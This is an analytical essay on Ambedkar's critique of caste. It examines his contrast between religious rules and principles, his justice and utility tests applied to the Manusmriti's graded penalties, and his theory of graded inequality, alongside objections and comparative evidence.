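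In part 24, Ambedkar bases his religion of principles on liberty, equality and fraternity. According to The Loop's *Bhimrao Ambedkar as theorist of democracy*, these fall somewhere between timeless commands and a morality that merely grows out of a group's customs. In part 23 Ambedkar says that true religion consists of principles that apply to all races, countries and times, but in part 25 he says that nothing is eternal and that people must be ready to revise the standards by which they judge. These statements are compatible if the principles stay the same while people's understanding of what they require improves, but he doesn't say so.

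### A guest at midday

Manu's rules of hospitality (3.110–112) illustrate the distinction. Under these rules, a Kshatriya, Vaishya or Shudra does not count as a guest in a Brahmin's house. The householder may feed a visiting Kshatriya after the Brahmins have eaten, and may feed a Vaishya or Shudra with the servants, as a kindness.

Suppose a Shudra traveller arrives at midday. Once the householder knows the man's varna, he can send him to eat with the servants without asking whether the man is old, has walked all night, or will be humiliated by the seating. If the traveller later returns the invitation, another rule (4.223) forbids a learned Brahmin to eat a Shudra's cooked food, though the Brahmin may take enough raw grain for one night if he has nothing else to live on.

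Now suppose the householder accepts a principle of equal respect, that birth is never a reason to treat someone as worth less than others. This doesn't tell him where the traveller should sit. He has to ask whether he would send an unknown Brahmin to eat with the servants and, if not, what reason other than birth he has for sending this traveller there. The traveller might be ill, might prefer the servants' company, or might fear punishment from his own caste for sitting beside a Brahmin. If the householder overlooked that fear and insisted on sharing a meal, he would have made a mistake, but one he could recognise and learn from. This is what Ambedkar means by an act that is wrong but responsible.

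Ambedkar was already thinking about such rules as a student at Columbia. "Castes in India", a paper he read there in May 1916, criticises the ethnologist Nesfield for treating the refusal to eat with outsiders as a defining feature of caste. Ambedkar says that a closed group naturally eats together, and that the habit only later took on "the prohibitory character of a religious injunction". This account of a dining rule as a habit that came to be prescribed is close to the definition of rules he gave in 1936.

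The distinction between rules and principles also helps to explain why organised inter-caste dinners did not satisfy Ambedkar. A host who seats an Untouchable beside him only because his reform society requires it is still obeying a rule, and has not given up the belief in caste that made the rule necessary.

### Does obeying a rule remove responsibility?

Ambedkar's first premise is that responsibility is the essence of a truly religious act, and he doesn't argue for it. Someone who fasts because God commanded it might reply that obedience is what makes the fast religious. By Ambedkar's definition, much of what the world's believers do is not religion. He is entitled to that ideal, but an orthodox Hindu who does not share it has no reason to accept what follows from it.

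The second premise is too broad. A surgeon who works through a checklist is still responsible for her patient, and may have adopted the list because she knows tired people forget things. The textbook Ambedkar marked quotes John Stuart Mill's comparison with sailors, who go to sea with their astronomical tables already worked out. Dewey grants that Mill has a point but warns against taking the rules of the past literally as tests for the present. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he similarly says that people should revise and adapt old rules rather than throw them away or stick to them obstinately.

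A person can be responsible for following a rule if she understands it and would drop it if it did harm. Manu's ban on scorning the sources of dharma (2.11) leaves a Hindu little room to drop a harmful rule. Ambedkar's point is therefore much stronger against rules that nobody may reject than against rules in general. In that narrower form, it extends his attack on scriptural authority and depends on how complete that authority was.

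If obeying a rule removed responsibility, Ambedkar could not hold caste Hindus responsible for untouchability. He partly accepts this in part 20, when he says that Hindus keep caste because they are deeply religious and that the fault lies in their religion. Yet the whole speech urges them to discard that religion, which makes sense only if they are responsible for keeping it. It is more plausible that rules weaken people's sense of responsibility by giving them an answer before they notice a question. This is a psychological claim, like his claim about penance and the train journey, and he gives no more evidence for it than for that one.

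No one can follow a rule entirely mechanically. Dewey asks how a person would know that the case in front of him calls for the rule of honesty. Manu's householder also has to decide whether the stranger at his door is telling the truth about his varna.

### Duties the law books lay on everyone

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that the law books also contain sadharana dharma. Manu 10.63 sums up the duties of all four varnas as non-injury, truthfulness, not stealing, purity and control of the senses. Yajnavalkya 1.122 gives a longer list, which includes generosity and compassion, and says it is for all. Manu 6.92 names ten marks of dharma, including patience, forgiveness, truthfulness and freedom from anger. Modern Hindus often quote this verse as a universal ethic, but the verse before it addresses the twice-born, which excludes Shudras and Untouchables.

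Precepts such as "be truthful" are not recipes, because they leave a person plenty to decide. Manu sometimes treats truthfulness as one consideration among several. Under 8.104, a witness should lie if the truth would lead to the death of a member of any of the four varnas, because the lie is then better than the truth. This is reasoning from a principle, and it counts the life of a Shudra alongside the life of a Brahmin. If Ambedkar is claiming that the law books contain only rules, he is wrong.

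Ambedkar allows that Hindu scripture may contain principles, but claims that they do not form "the governing part of a Hindu's life". The Manusmriti is good evidence for this, at least as far as the text goes. Verse 5.44 counts injury that the Veda prescribes as non-injury, so the general duty of non-injury cannot be used to criticise a prescribed animal sacrifice. About ten verses before the summary of general duties in 10.63, the text requires Chandalas, one of the groups it ranks lowest, to live outside the village and receive their food in broken dishes. Manu evidently saw no conflict between this and non-injury. A reformer could see one, but the text doesn't give the general duty priority.

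Ambedkar makes a bigger concession in Riddle 22, where he says that if all persons are parts of Brahma, the single reality of the Upanishads, then all are equal, and that no doctrine could give democracy a stronger foundation. He asks why this idea remained "only philosophy" and never became the basis of dharma, and, as Stroud notes, he does not conclude that Hinduism is democratic. By the 1950s, then, his complaint was that Hindu social rules did not reflect Hindus' universal principles, and he no longer suggested that Hindus might lack such principles.

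### Would calling it law make it easier to change?

The last steps of the argument are more a tactic than a proof. Many believers, including orthodox Jews and Muslims, regard their law as religious and see no mistake in combining the two. Hindus could agree that the Manusmriti is law and add that its authority comes from God or the Veda. Calling it law won't persuade them to amend it unless they have already stopped thinking it sacred.

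The Hindu Code Bill, over which Ambedkar left the cabinet, tested this idea. People who thought Hindu family law sacred fiercely opposed the bill, but Parliament passed much of it as four separate acts in 1955 and 1956. Legislators could change the law without first convincing every orthodox Hindu that it had never been religion. The acts did much less to change whom people chose to marry.

### One book and licensed priests

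In part 24, immediately after condemning a religion of rules, Ambedkar proposes strict rules for Hinduism. He wants one standard book acceptable to all Hindus. The Vedas, Shastras and Puranas should lose their sacred authority by law, and the state should penalise anyone who preaches their doctrines. He would prefer to abolish the priesthood, but because that seems impossible, he would open it to every Hindu who passes a state examination and holds a sanad, or licence. Ceremonies performed by unlicensed priests would be invalid, and the priests could be punished. Priests would be servants of the state, which would limit their number, as it did for the Indian Civil Service, and could discipline them over their "morals, beliefs, and worship".

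Ambedkar denies that any of this is revolutionary. He points out that engineers, doctors and lawyers must show competence, while a priest only has to be born into the right caste. That is a fair argument for examinations and open entry. Licensing priests is also consistent with part 23, because he objects to unchangeable rules presented as religion, and a licensing act is openly a law that a later parliament could amend. The act would govern who may officiate without regulating how worshippers live.

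This defence doesn't cover the penalties for preaching or the control of priests' beliefs. If a religious act must be responsible, a priest whose employer can punish him for his beliefs is badly placed to perform one. The ban also conflicts with Ambedkar's suggestion, a few paragraphs later in part 24, that Hindus might draw principles of liberty, equality and fraternity from the Upanishads. Hindus count the Upanishads as part of the Veda, so someone who preached those principles from them could be breaking his law, unless the standard book had already adopted them. He doesn't say who would write that book or what would happen to Hindus who didn't accept it.

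Dewey warns against this kind of scheme in his textbook. He says that absolute rules need superior authorities to declare and enforce them, and he quotes John Locke on how much power a man gains by being "the dictator of principles". Ambedkar had also underlined a passage in which Dewey calls liberty of thought and expression "the most successful device ever hit upon for reconciling tranquillity with progress". The constitution whose drafting Ambedkar later oversaw adopted nothing like the scheme. It guarantees the freedom to profess, practise and propagate religion, while allowing the state to reform Hindu institutions.

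### The case for some rules

Replacing rules with principles gives more power to whoever does the judging. Dewey admits that everyone favours justice in the abstract but that well-meaning people draw opposite conclusions from it about tariffs or trade unions. This is a particular danger under caste. A Brahmin householder who had grown up thinking Shudras inferior might consult his sense of justice and still send the traveller to eat with the servants, because he thought that was what a Shudra was due. Dewey's remedy is sympathy, which means trying to see a situation from the other person's position. Ambedkar had less reason to rely on sympathy, because he thought caste had destroyed fellow feeling between groups. He could answer that his principles are more definite than "justice", and that equality rules out the householder's reason, but the householder would still be judging his own conduct.

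When people's access to water was at stake, Ambedkar chose a rule over judgement. The constitution specifically prohibits excluding anyone, on grounds of caste, from shops, public restaurants and hotels, or from wells and tanks that the state maintains or has dedicated to the public. A restaurant owner can know that he must serve a Dalit customer without holding the principle of equal respect or reasoning well from it. The rule is useful because it leaves him so little to decide, which is the feature Ambedkar calls mechanical in part 23. Developers face a similar choice between fixed rules and judgement when they write documents setting out values for AI systems.

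Ambedkar could accept this and still keep the distinction. Rules would then be acceptable where people can see the principle behind them and have the power to change them. His own religion had both principles and rules. Stroud notes that *The Buddha and His Dhamma* treats ahimsa, or non-injury, as a principle of loving all beings so that one does not wish to kill any. But Ambedkar also gave the converts at Nagpur 22 vows, several of which are plain prohibitions.

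## Judging a religion by justice and utility

In part 23 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar told Hindus to live by principles, but he did not explain how to judge whether a religion's principles are good. He proposed two tests for this, justice and utility, in "Philosophy of Hinduism", which he was still writing in 1941 or later.

### Where the two tests come from

Ambedkar defines a religion as an ideal scheme of divine government whose purpose is to make the social order a moral one. To find a standard for judging such schemes, he studies the revolutions that religion has gone through. He uses the one that changed people's ideas of what God owes to a community and what a community owes to its members. He sets aside the best-known revolution, in which astronomy and biology became independent of theology, because it only reduced the range of subjects that religion covered.

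Ambedkar takes his history of that change mostly from *The Religion of the Semites* by the Scottish scholar William Robertson Smith, which he quotes for pages at a time. According to Smith, an ancient god belonged to one people, as its father or king. Worship was a public duty with fixed forms, and nobody asked whether a worshipper believed in it. If the community did well, one man's misery did not discredit the god, and his neighbours might take it as proof that he was an evildoer. Modern believers think of God as impartial, and each of them has to justify his faith by his own conviction.

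Ambedkar concludes that in ancient society the end was society itself, so an act was judged good if it was useful to society. In modern society the end is the individual, so an act is judged by whether it does him justice. Ambedkar leaves open which standard is morally better and applies both, so a defender of caste who rejects the modern test still has to meet the ancient one.

This derivation has gaps. Smith was writing about Hebrews, Arabs and Phoenicians, and Ambedkar offers no evidence that Indian religion went through the same change. Even if it did, the newer standard might not be the right one. Ambedkar also blurs the two tests. He cites John Stuart Mill's view that justice and utility are not necessarily opposed, and takes it to mean that whatever is unjust to an individual cannot be useful to society. Mill's claim is weaker, and if Ambedkar's version were true, the second test would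 be redundant.

Ambedkar takes his definition of justice from a "Professor Bergbon", presumably the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who says that justice has always suggested equality, proportion and compensation. Ambedkar argues that if all men are equal, they share one essence, which entitles them to the same fundamental rights and to equal liberty. He concludes that justice is "simply another name for liberty equality and fraternity". This conclusion leaves out proportion, which a traditionalist could keep by saying that justice gives each person what suits his station. He could also deny that all men are equal, the premise on which the equal rights depend.

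### Are all religions equally good?

Ambedkar expects Hindus to refuse to put their religion on trial, either because religion does not matter or because all religions are good. He replies to the first objection that religion tells a Hindu how to name a child, what work to do, whom to marry and what to eat. He adds that a religious ideal can make people act against their immediate interests, while a secular ideal holds them only as long as it benefits them. His claim about secular ideals is too strong, since people have died for nations and revolutions that gave them nothing in return.

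He blames the second view on the study of comparative religion, which discredited the claim that only revealed religions are true but left people thinking that all religions are equally good. He quotes the Dutch scholar C. P. Tiele, who wrote that religion has united nations and torn them apart, and has both served tyrants and broken their chains. Ambedkar's point is that nobody should call such a force good without examining the ideal it serves. (The printed text says that one "can" accept it as good, an obvious slip for "cannot".)

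This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all religions have equally good effects. Many modern Hindus hold a different view, that all religions are paths to the same God. That view gives them no reason to refuse Ambedkar's trial, because two religions could lead to the same God and still have very different effects on their followers.

### Slavery, marriage and the courts

On equality, Ambedkar starts with slavery. Manu lists seven kinds of slave, and Ambedkar says Manu let the higher varnas enslave only Shudras. A verse Ambedkar does not cite (8.412) supports him, because it fines a Brahmin who forces twice-born men to do a slave's work. In practice members of the other varnas did become slaves, so the later lawgiver Narada protected the ranking by ruling that nobody could be the slave of someone from a lower varna, unless he had abandoned the duties of his own. Ambedkar points out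 that unrestricted slavery would at least have been a levelling force, since a Brahmin might have become the slave of an Untouchable.

Marriage follows the same pattern. Manu prefers a man to marry within his varna, but lets him take further wives from the varnas below (3.12–13). A Brahmin man can therefore marry into any of the four varnas, and a Shudra man only into his own. The rule is reversed for women, so a Brahmin woman can marry only a Brahmin man.

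In court, the judge tells a Brahmin witness to "declare" but warns a Shudra that perjury is as bad as every crime that men can commit (8.88). The king fines and banishes men of the lower three varnas for false evidence, but banishes a Brahmin without a fine (8.123). In the translation at IntraText, a man who is a Brahmin only by birth may interpret the law to the king, but a Shudra may never do so. A kingdom where a Shudra settles the law will sink "like a cow in a morass" (8.20–21).

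Punishments also depend on rank. If a man of the lowest class sits on the same seat as one of the highest, the king brands and banishes him or has his buttock gashed (8.281). For adultery, a Brahmin has his head shaved, while other men would be executed (8.379). The king may never execute a Brahmin, whatever his crimes, and must banish him unhurt with his property (8.380). The penance for intentionally killing a virtuous Kshatriya is a quarter of the penance for killing a Brahmin. It falls to an eighth for a Vaishya and a sixteenth for a Shudra (11.127).

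The Brahmin's immunity had a limit that Ambedkar does not mention. Under 8.350, a man may kill someone who comes to murder him, even if the attacker is a learned Brahmin. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on killing Brahmins, and Lubin (2023) notes that the jurist Vijnaneshvara used it to illustrate how to handle conflicts between smriti rules.

### The price of an insult

The clearest case is defamation, because Manu sets out the penalties in both directions. The amounts are in panas, a small coin.

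| The other man | His penalty for insulting a Brahmin (8.267) | The Brahmin's fine for insulting him (8.268) |
|---|---|---|
| Kshatriya | 100 | 50 |
| Vaishya | 150 or 200 | 25 |
| Shudra | Corporal punishment | 12 |

For the same words, a Kshatriya is fined twice as much as a Brahmin, and a Vaishya six or eight times as much. A Shudra's punishment can't be compared with these fines because it is physical. The term for it, vadha, can mean anything from a beating to death, and Ambedkar quotes an old English translation that renders it as whipping.

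The wording of the rules is fairly certain. Jha gives the same three fines for the Brahmin. In the commentary Jha translates, Medhatithi explains that these fines cover every kind of defamation except accusing someone of a grievous offence, which has its own penalties. Enjoy Learning Sanskrit's *manu-smṛtiḥ* prints a reading of 8.267 in which a Vaishya pays only fifty or a hundred. But Narada repeats the rule almost word for word with 150 or 200, which fits the rising scale much better.

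Ambedkar leaves out the next verse (8.269), which sets a fine of twelve panas for a twice-born man who insults an equal. A Brahmin paid no more for insulting another Brahmin than for insulting a Shudra, so the fines do not simply rise with the victim's rank. This does not help the Shudra, though, because the twice-born paid only fines for insulting one another.

Other law books made the pattern a general principle. Under Brihaspati's code, as translated at Sacred Texts, equals who abuse each other receive equal punishment, while an inferior receives double and a superior half. Brihaspati also limits the Brahmin's small fine for abusing a Shudra to cases where the Shudra is virtuous and has done no wrong, and treats abusing a Shudra without virtue as no offence.

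### The theft rule

For theft, liability rises with caste instead. Under 8.337–338, a Shudra's liability is eightfold, a Vaishya's sixteenfold, a Kshatriya's thirty-twofold and a Brahmin's sixty-fourfold, or even a hundred or 128 times. Enjoy Learning Sanskrit notes that kilbisha, the word for this liability, can mean guilt or penalty, so the verses might be about sin and not fines. But the verse before them certainly sets a fine, making the king pay a thousand panas where a common man would pay one. Ambedkar quotes the verse on the king's fine in a passage about the king's duty to punish people who neglect their work, and stops just before the theft rule.

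Ambedkar should have dealt with the Manusmriti's rule on theft, because he says that Manu graded punishments to protect the dignity of the high and keep the low in their place. The rule serves neither purpose, since it treats a thief of higher rank as more to blame on the assumption that he should know better. The Manusmriti therefore does not always favour Brahmins.

The rule is weaker evidence against the claim that Hindu law denies equality, because the penalty still depends on the thief's birth. An educated Shudra would pay less than an ignorant Brahmin. Manu also narrows what counts as theft by letting a Brahmin confidently take the goods of his Shudra slave, on the ground that a slave can own nothing (8.417). A thief's high rank makes the offence worse, but an offender's low rank makes an insult, an assault or sitting on the wrong seat much worse, and these are largely offences against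 rank itself. A defender can therefore use the theft rule as evidence that privilege carried obligations, but not as evidence that the courts were fair to Shudras.

### Liberty and fraternity

Ambedkar takes his account of liberty from the English political theorist Harold Laski, who held that freedom is worth little without social equality, economic security and access to knowledge. Manu's rules do not meet the condition of social equality, for the reasons above. As for economic security, Manu gives a Shudra one occupation, to serve the other varnas (1.91), and tells the king to compel merchants and servants to do their work (8.418). Ambedkar cites Plato's definition of a slave as someone who accepts from another the purposes that control his conduct, and says it fits the Shudra even if nobody owns him.

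Ambedkar describes the rules on a servant's pay as a maximum wage law because they entitle the Shudra to leftover food, old clothes and worn furniture (10.125). This is only partly fair, because the preceding verse, which he also quotes, is closer to a minimum wage. It requires masters to set a suitable maintenance based on the servant's ability, his industry and the number of people he supports. The clearer limit is in 10.129, which forbids a Shudra to accumulate wealth even if he is able to, because a rich Shudra "gives pain to Brahmans".

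Manu bars Shudras from studying the Veda, and Gautama prescribes molten lead in the ears for a Shudra who deliberately listens to it. Ambedkar argues that reading and writing went with Vedic study, so the ban condemned most Hindus to illiteracy. This is his weakest inference here, because Brahmins taught the Veda from memory and did not need writing, and Ambedkar himself says that merchants taught their sons arithmetic and languages. He is also wrong that no other society ever made it a crime for common people to acquire knowledge, since several American slave states did.

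For Ambedkar, fraternity is a feeling that makes the good of others matter to a person as naturally as his own physical needs. He thinks it grows when people share births, marriages, deaths and meals, and Hindus of different castes shared none of these. He doesn't think sermons about the children of God can produce it. He describes coffee houses and maternity homes for single castes, charities for one sub-caste of Brahmins, and separate places to burn the dead. These observations of his own society are much better evidence than the epic stories he retells at length. He treats one story, in which the Brahmin warrior Parashurama wipes out the Kshatriyas twenty-one times, as a record of class war.

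Ambedkar ends the justice test by conceding that he could have stopped at equality, because liberty and fraternity depend on it. He quotes the historian Lord Acton's view that inequality grew out of historical circumstances and nobody ever adopted it as a creed. Ambedkar replies that Hinduism is the exception, because Hindus preach inequality as sacred doctrine and profess it without shame.

### A division of labourers

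The utility test is whether caste is good for society, whatever it does to individuals. Many Hindus defended caste as a division of labour, which every civilised society needs. Ambedkar answers that it is "also a division of labourers". Caste sorts people at birth into closed, ranked groups and attaches work to each group, whereas an ordinary division of labour lets people move between jobs.

Ambedkar argues that caste is inefficient as well as unfair. It assigns work by parents' status rather than by ability. A man who cannot enter another caste's trade may starve when his own declines, so Ambedkar blames caste for much of India's unemployment. Some necessary jobs bring such disgrace that the people who do them only want to escape. Brahmins may study but learn to despise manual labour, while Shudras do that labour but may not study, so neither group improves the way things are made. He also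 argues that when only Kshatriyas fight, a country loses the war if it loses one battle.

The Manusmriti is slightly more flexible than this suggests, but only for some people. A Brahmin who cannot support himself may live as a soldier, or failing that as a farmer or trader (10.81–82), and the other twice-born may also take up lower work in hard times. But if a man of low birth lives by the occupation of a higher varna, the king must seize his property and banish him (10.96). The rules thus protected the higher varnas from unemployment by opening other people's trades to them, which is a stronger argument than Ambedkar's.

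His history is less reliable. He says that Indian production never advanced beyond the technique of primitive man, although India exported fine cotton and high-quality steel for centuries. In his military argument, he ignores the many soldiers who were not Kshatriyas, including the Mahars of his own family. He also says little about how caste helped its members. A jati could train its young, lend them money and support them when they were ill, and a full test of utility would weigh those benefits against the losses. The loss of talent is hard to dispute, though, since a society that lets only some of its children study will waste the abilities of the rest.

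### The verdict

Ambedkar concludes that Hinduism fails both tests because its ideal centres on one class, the Brahmins, rather than on the individual or society, and whatever serves them counts as right. He describes the result as "Superman's heaven and the common man's damnation". As evidence, he cites verses in which the Brahmin is the lord of all creation (1.93), owns everything in the world (1.100), and is a great divinity whether he is ignorant or learned (9.317).

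The word "superman" refers to Friedrich Nietzsche, who praised the Manusmriti in *The Antichrist* and placed it far above the Bible. Ambedkar, writing when the Nazis claimed Nietzsche as a forerunner, uses this praise to discredit the Manusmriti. He then judges Manu worse than Nietzsche, because Nietzsche's supermen had to earn their position by merit. The comparison adds little to his case, since a book can't be faulted for who admires it.

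The verdict is also too simple, because the law books protect every rank against the ones below it. Brihaspati fines a Vaishya twice as much for abusing a Kshatriya as he fines a Kshatriya for abusing a Vaishya, and no Brahmin gains from that rule. This protection helps to explain why the caste order lasted.

Some Hindus would object that Ambedkar judges Hindu moral philosophy by a law book. He replies that Hindus never separated law from moral duty, because dharma has meant both since the Rig-Veda. He also points to a list of sins in the law book ascribed to Vishnu, where stealing a Brahmin's gold is in the same class as killing a Brahmin, and serving a Shudra makes a man unworthy to receive alms. He treats the Upanishads separately and says they had no effect on how Hindus lived.

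### Are the standards modern and Western?

Nearly every authority Ambedkar cites for his standards is European, and his justice test assumes that people are equal. A critic who simply assumes equality and then finds that caste violates it gives believers in caste no reason to change their minds. To that extent, the charge of begging the question is correct.

But the standards also have Indian precedents. In a pillar edict of the third century BCE, the emperor Ashoka asked for uniformity in judicial procedure and punishment, although some scholars think he meant consistency between districts rather than equality between classes. The Madhura Sutta, an early Buddhist dialogue, is more explicit. A monk asks a king what he would do with a burglar from each of the four varnas, and the king says he would punish them all alike, because each has become simply a thief. Both texts are probably older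 than the Manusmriti. European philosophy has also defended ranked roles. In Plato's *Republic*, justice consists of each class doing its own work.

Two of Ambedkar's arguments also work without the assumption of equality. The first is the utility test. Manu himself says that the varnas exist for "the prosperity of the worlds", in the translation in Fordham University's *The Laws of Manu* (1.31), so if the system makes society poorer and weaker, it fails by its own standard. The second concerns purification from sin. According to Manu, the sacraments cleanse a person of sin and fit him for union with Brahman (2.26–28), and the life of renunciation leads to the same goal (6.85). He reserves these for twice-born men, and lets Shudras imitate the household rites only without the Vedic texts. Ambedkar asks whether a Shudra does not also need purifying from sin. Manu can hardly deny it, since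 he threatens the Shudra witness with the guilt of every crime. An orthodox defender could reply that a Shudra earns his reward by service, but that explains how he manages without the sacraments, not why he may not have them.

Ambedkar exaggerates when he compares Manu with other lawgivers. He claims that injustice anywhere else must pale beside Manu's code, and that non-Hindu criminal law gives all offenders the same penalty. Many ancient codes graded penalties by rank. Under the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon in the eighteenth century BCE, an upper-class man who blinded an equal lost an eye, but one who blinded a commoner paid sixty shekels of silver. A slave who struck an upper-class man on the cheek lost an ear. Roman imperial courts exiled well-born criminals and crucified poor ones for the same crimes. In England, educated men could escape hanging for many felonies by claiming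 the privileges of the clergy, which Parliament did not abolish until 1827.

Graded penalties do not make the Manusmriti unusually wicked for its time. But unlike Hammurabi's laws, people still treated it as sacred in the 1940s. Ambedkar was asking whether Hindus should go on living by it, and Babylonian customs have no bearing on that.

### Ranked duties instead of equal rights

A traditionalist can reject equality as a measure of a religion without defending cruelty. On this view, society is like the body from which the varnas are said to have come. A body needs hands as well as a head, and it is no injustice to the hands that they cannot see. The traditionalist can add that the varnas have duties to one another, and that Ambedkar distorts the system by listing what the lower ranks owe and leaving out what they receive.

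The Manusmriti supports this reading in many places. The householder and his wife eat only after their guests and servants have eaten (3.116). A king who collects taxes without protecting his people goes to hell (8.307). A Brahmin should shrink from honour as if it were poison (2.162) and should ideally store no more food than he needs for the day. A Brahmin who steals is fined at least eight times as much as a Shudra. A table of fines for insults leaves out these burdens, which come with the privileges.

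The traditionalist can add that people earn their rank by their actions in past lives, and that a Shudra who serves well will have a higher birth next time (9.335). Over many lives, then, everyone gets what they deserve, which satisfies the idea of proportion that Ambedkar quoted and then dropped. On this view, equal rights leave people without a settled place, so they must compete for the work and respect that their station would have guaranteed.

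Ambedkar discusses one version of this defence, in which the Shudra is a ward and the three higher varnas are his guardians. On this view, the Shudra doesn't need wealth, education or weapons, because the others will support, advise and protect him. Ambedkar calls the theory "simple and alluring", but says it is neither fool-proof nor knave-proof, because it provides no remedy if the guardians are incompetent or combine against the ward. He grants that classes must depend on one another, but thinks nobody should have to depend on others for education or self-defence, because people need these to protect themselves when others fail them.

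The law books support this reply more strongly than Ambedkar does. If the duties were reciprocal, a Shudra could remind a Brahmin of his. But under Manu 8.272, if a Shudra presumes to instruct Brahmins about their duty, the king has hot oil poured into his mouth and ears. A Shudra cannot interpret the law to the king, and he cannot leave the relationship, because he remains a servant by nature even if his master frees him (8.414). The higher varnas do have duties to him, but he has no way to claim them. A Brahmin keeps his rank however badly he performs his duties, since even an ignorant Brahmin counts as a great divinity.

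Ambedkar does not answer the argument from past lives in these pages. He would probably compare it with the ancient belief he found in Smith, that a man's misery proves his guilt. He could also say that nobody can check what a Shudra did in an earlier life, so the people who benefit from his low position decide that he deserves it. This gives an outsider good reason to distrust the doctrine, but it does not prove it false. A traditionalist who sincerely believes it can still say that equality is the wrong measure, but he would then have to explain why a just order needs to punish the people it ranks lowest for speaking about it.

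## Graded inequality and why caste hierarchy lasts

Manu's penalties protected each rank against the ones below it. Ambedkar thought this helped explain why India had had no social revolution when other countries had, a question that had "incessantly troubled" him. The lower castes far outnumbered the Brahmins, and many of their members resented their position. But every group except the lowest had someone beneath it and would lose that advantage in a revolution. He called this arrangement graded inequality.

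### More than a ladder of incomes

Ambedkar explains graded inequality in "The Hindu Social Order: Its Essential Principles", a draft chapter for a book on India and communism. Plain inequality places one group over another, as masters are over slaves, while graded inequality ranks a series of groups so that each except the lowest has another below it. He counts five groups, the four varnas and the Untouchables below them.

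Most societies have more than two levels of wealth, but caste is distinctive because its order of precedence is, in Ambedkar's words, "spiritual, moral and legal". In part 21 of *Annihilation of Caste* he adds that a caste's religious and social rights increase with its grade. Manu's rules for schoolboys follow this pattern even in small details. A Brahmin boy receives the sacred thread in the eighth year after conception, a Kshatriya in the eleventh and a Vaishya in the twelfth. The Brahmin's staff reaches his hair, the Kshatriya's his forehead and the Vaishya's his nose. A Shudra gets neither thread nor staff. Ambedkar says that officials in the Bombay Presidency still graded famine relief in the same way, giving larger doles to people of high birth, and that a Congress minister had defended the practice.

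Class, in the ordinary sense, is less rigid than caste. A clerk may earn more than a porter and look down on him, but no rule stops the porter's son from becoming a clerk. A Hindu's privileges depended on his varna, not his merits, and he could not earn a place in another varna. Ambedkar accepts that every society has classes, but he objects to caste because it teaches groups to treat isolation from one another as an ideal.

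### Demands upward, threats downward

In another draft, "The Triumph of Brahmanism", Ambedkar argues that plain inequality does not last long, because it makes everyone at the bottom discontented and gives them a common enemy. Graded inequality, he says, prevents both general discontent and a united opposition. His example is Manu's marriage law, which lets men marry into lower varnas but not higher ones. The Kshatriya resents the Brahmin's advantage. But if he joined the Vaishyas and Shudras in abolishing the rule, he could marry Brahmin women and their men could marry Kshatriya women. He can already marry Vaishya and Shudra women, so he prefers to keep the rule.

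Ambedkar describes the same reaction in his own day. When a caste claims the right to dine and marry with the caste above it, "mischief-mongers", many of them Brahmins, remind it that it will have to grant the same right to the castes below, and the claim is "frozen". Karl Marx, who expected capitalism to divide society into two hostile camps, told workers that they had nothing to lose but their chains. Ambedkar thought this slogan useless in India because castes do have something to lose, some more than others. He concluded that nobody could mobilise Hindus in general against caste.

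The account is too strong in places. Ambedkar describes caste in the same volume as "an ascending scale of hatred", so there was plenty of discontent, and the real obstacle must be the failure to combine. The marriage example also works badly for the Shudra, who has no lower varna to marry into and so would lose nothing if the rule disappeared. His reluctance has to come from having Untouchables beneath him, whom the example leaves out. (It leaves out what women wanted, too.)

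Ambedkar also does not name a plain inequality that collapsed quickly. Examples are hard to find, because most slave societies also had poor free people who valued not being slaves. The American historian W. E. B. Du Bois described something similar in 1935 among poor white workers in the South, whose low pay came with a "public and psychological wage", the deference they could expect from Black people. Graded orders have also fallen, as in France, where the groups beneath the privileged clergy, nobles and guild masters combined for long enough to abolish those privileges after 1789.

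### A five-rank illustration

An invented example illustrates the mechanism. Each group cares only about rank, and its score is the number of groups below it minus the number above. The table gives the scores under three arrangements.

| Group | Caste as it stands | Caste abolished | Four varnas made equal, Untouchables left below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmins | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Kshatriyas | +2 | 0 | +1 |
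| Vaishyas | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Shudras | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Untouchables | −4 | 0 | −4 |

If each of the five groups gains a point for every group below it and loses one for every group above it, and abolishing caste sets every score to zero, then abolition helps the two lowest groups, hurts the two highest and makes no difference to the Vaishyas in the middle. Under plain inequality, with one group over four equals, the top group would score +4 and each of the others −1, so abolition would help four of the five.

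The last column shows a worse result for the Untouchables. A reform that levels only the four varnas also helps two groups and hurts two, but it has the support of the Vaishyas, and the Shudras prefer it to full abolition. The Untouchables gain nothing from it. At Mahad, Ambedkar had rejected a similar half-measure, the abolition of untouchability alone.

The illustration also shows a gap in Ambedkar's argument. With these scores, the Shudras still favour abolition over caste as it stands. They would oppose it only if they valued having one group below them more than three times as much as they minded each group above. The groups also differ in size. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey 2026), a review of research on caste and behaviour, reports that high castes and Dalits each make up about 21% of Indians today. If people voted by rank alone, those who gained from abolition would easily outnumber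 those who lost. Graded inequality makes it harder to unite against caste, but something else must explain why the majority did not prevail.

In part 17 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar says that the lower classes could not rebel because caste denied them weapons and schooling, and that they came to accept servitude as their fate. He also treats belief in scripture as a cause. In this passage the three upper varnas have agreed to "beat down the Shudra", which is much closer to plain inequality than to graded inequality. This account and the one based on graded inequality can both be true, since disarmament would explain why the lowest castes were weak and graded inequality would explain why the middle castes stayed loyal, but Ambedkar does not combine them.

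### Fear of being outcast

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) that caste rules could survive even if hardly anyone wanted them. In his model, anyone who breaks a caste rule becomes an outcast, and so does anyone who goes on dealing with an outcast. Suppose an employer could profit by giving a skilled job to a man whose caste may not do that work. The employer's customers would have to stop buying from him or become outcasts themselves, so he doesn't hire the man. Each person obeys because he expects everyone else to enforce the rule. A group could escape only if it were large enough to trade and work among its own members.

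Ambedkar had noticed the sanction. He says that a Hindu who breaks caste is sure to be outcast, whereas Sikhs and Muslims do not expel people for this. He also quotes a case from Lucknow, recorded by the colonial official E. A. H. Blunt, that is very close to Akerlof's model. Three sections of the Khatik caste ate together and intermarried. One section expelled a man, and when the headman of another invited him to dinner by mistake, all three sections joined in fining the headman thirty rupees. In a second dispute, a section expelled a man whose wife sold fruit in the street, but another section took him in for a fee of eighty rupees. The quarrels ended in court and the sections stopped marrying one another, so enforcing caste rules split one group into three.

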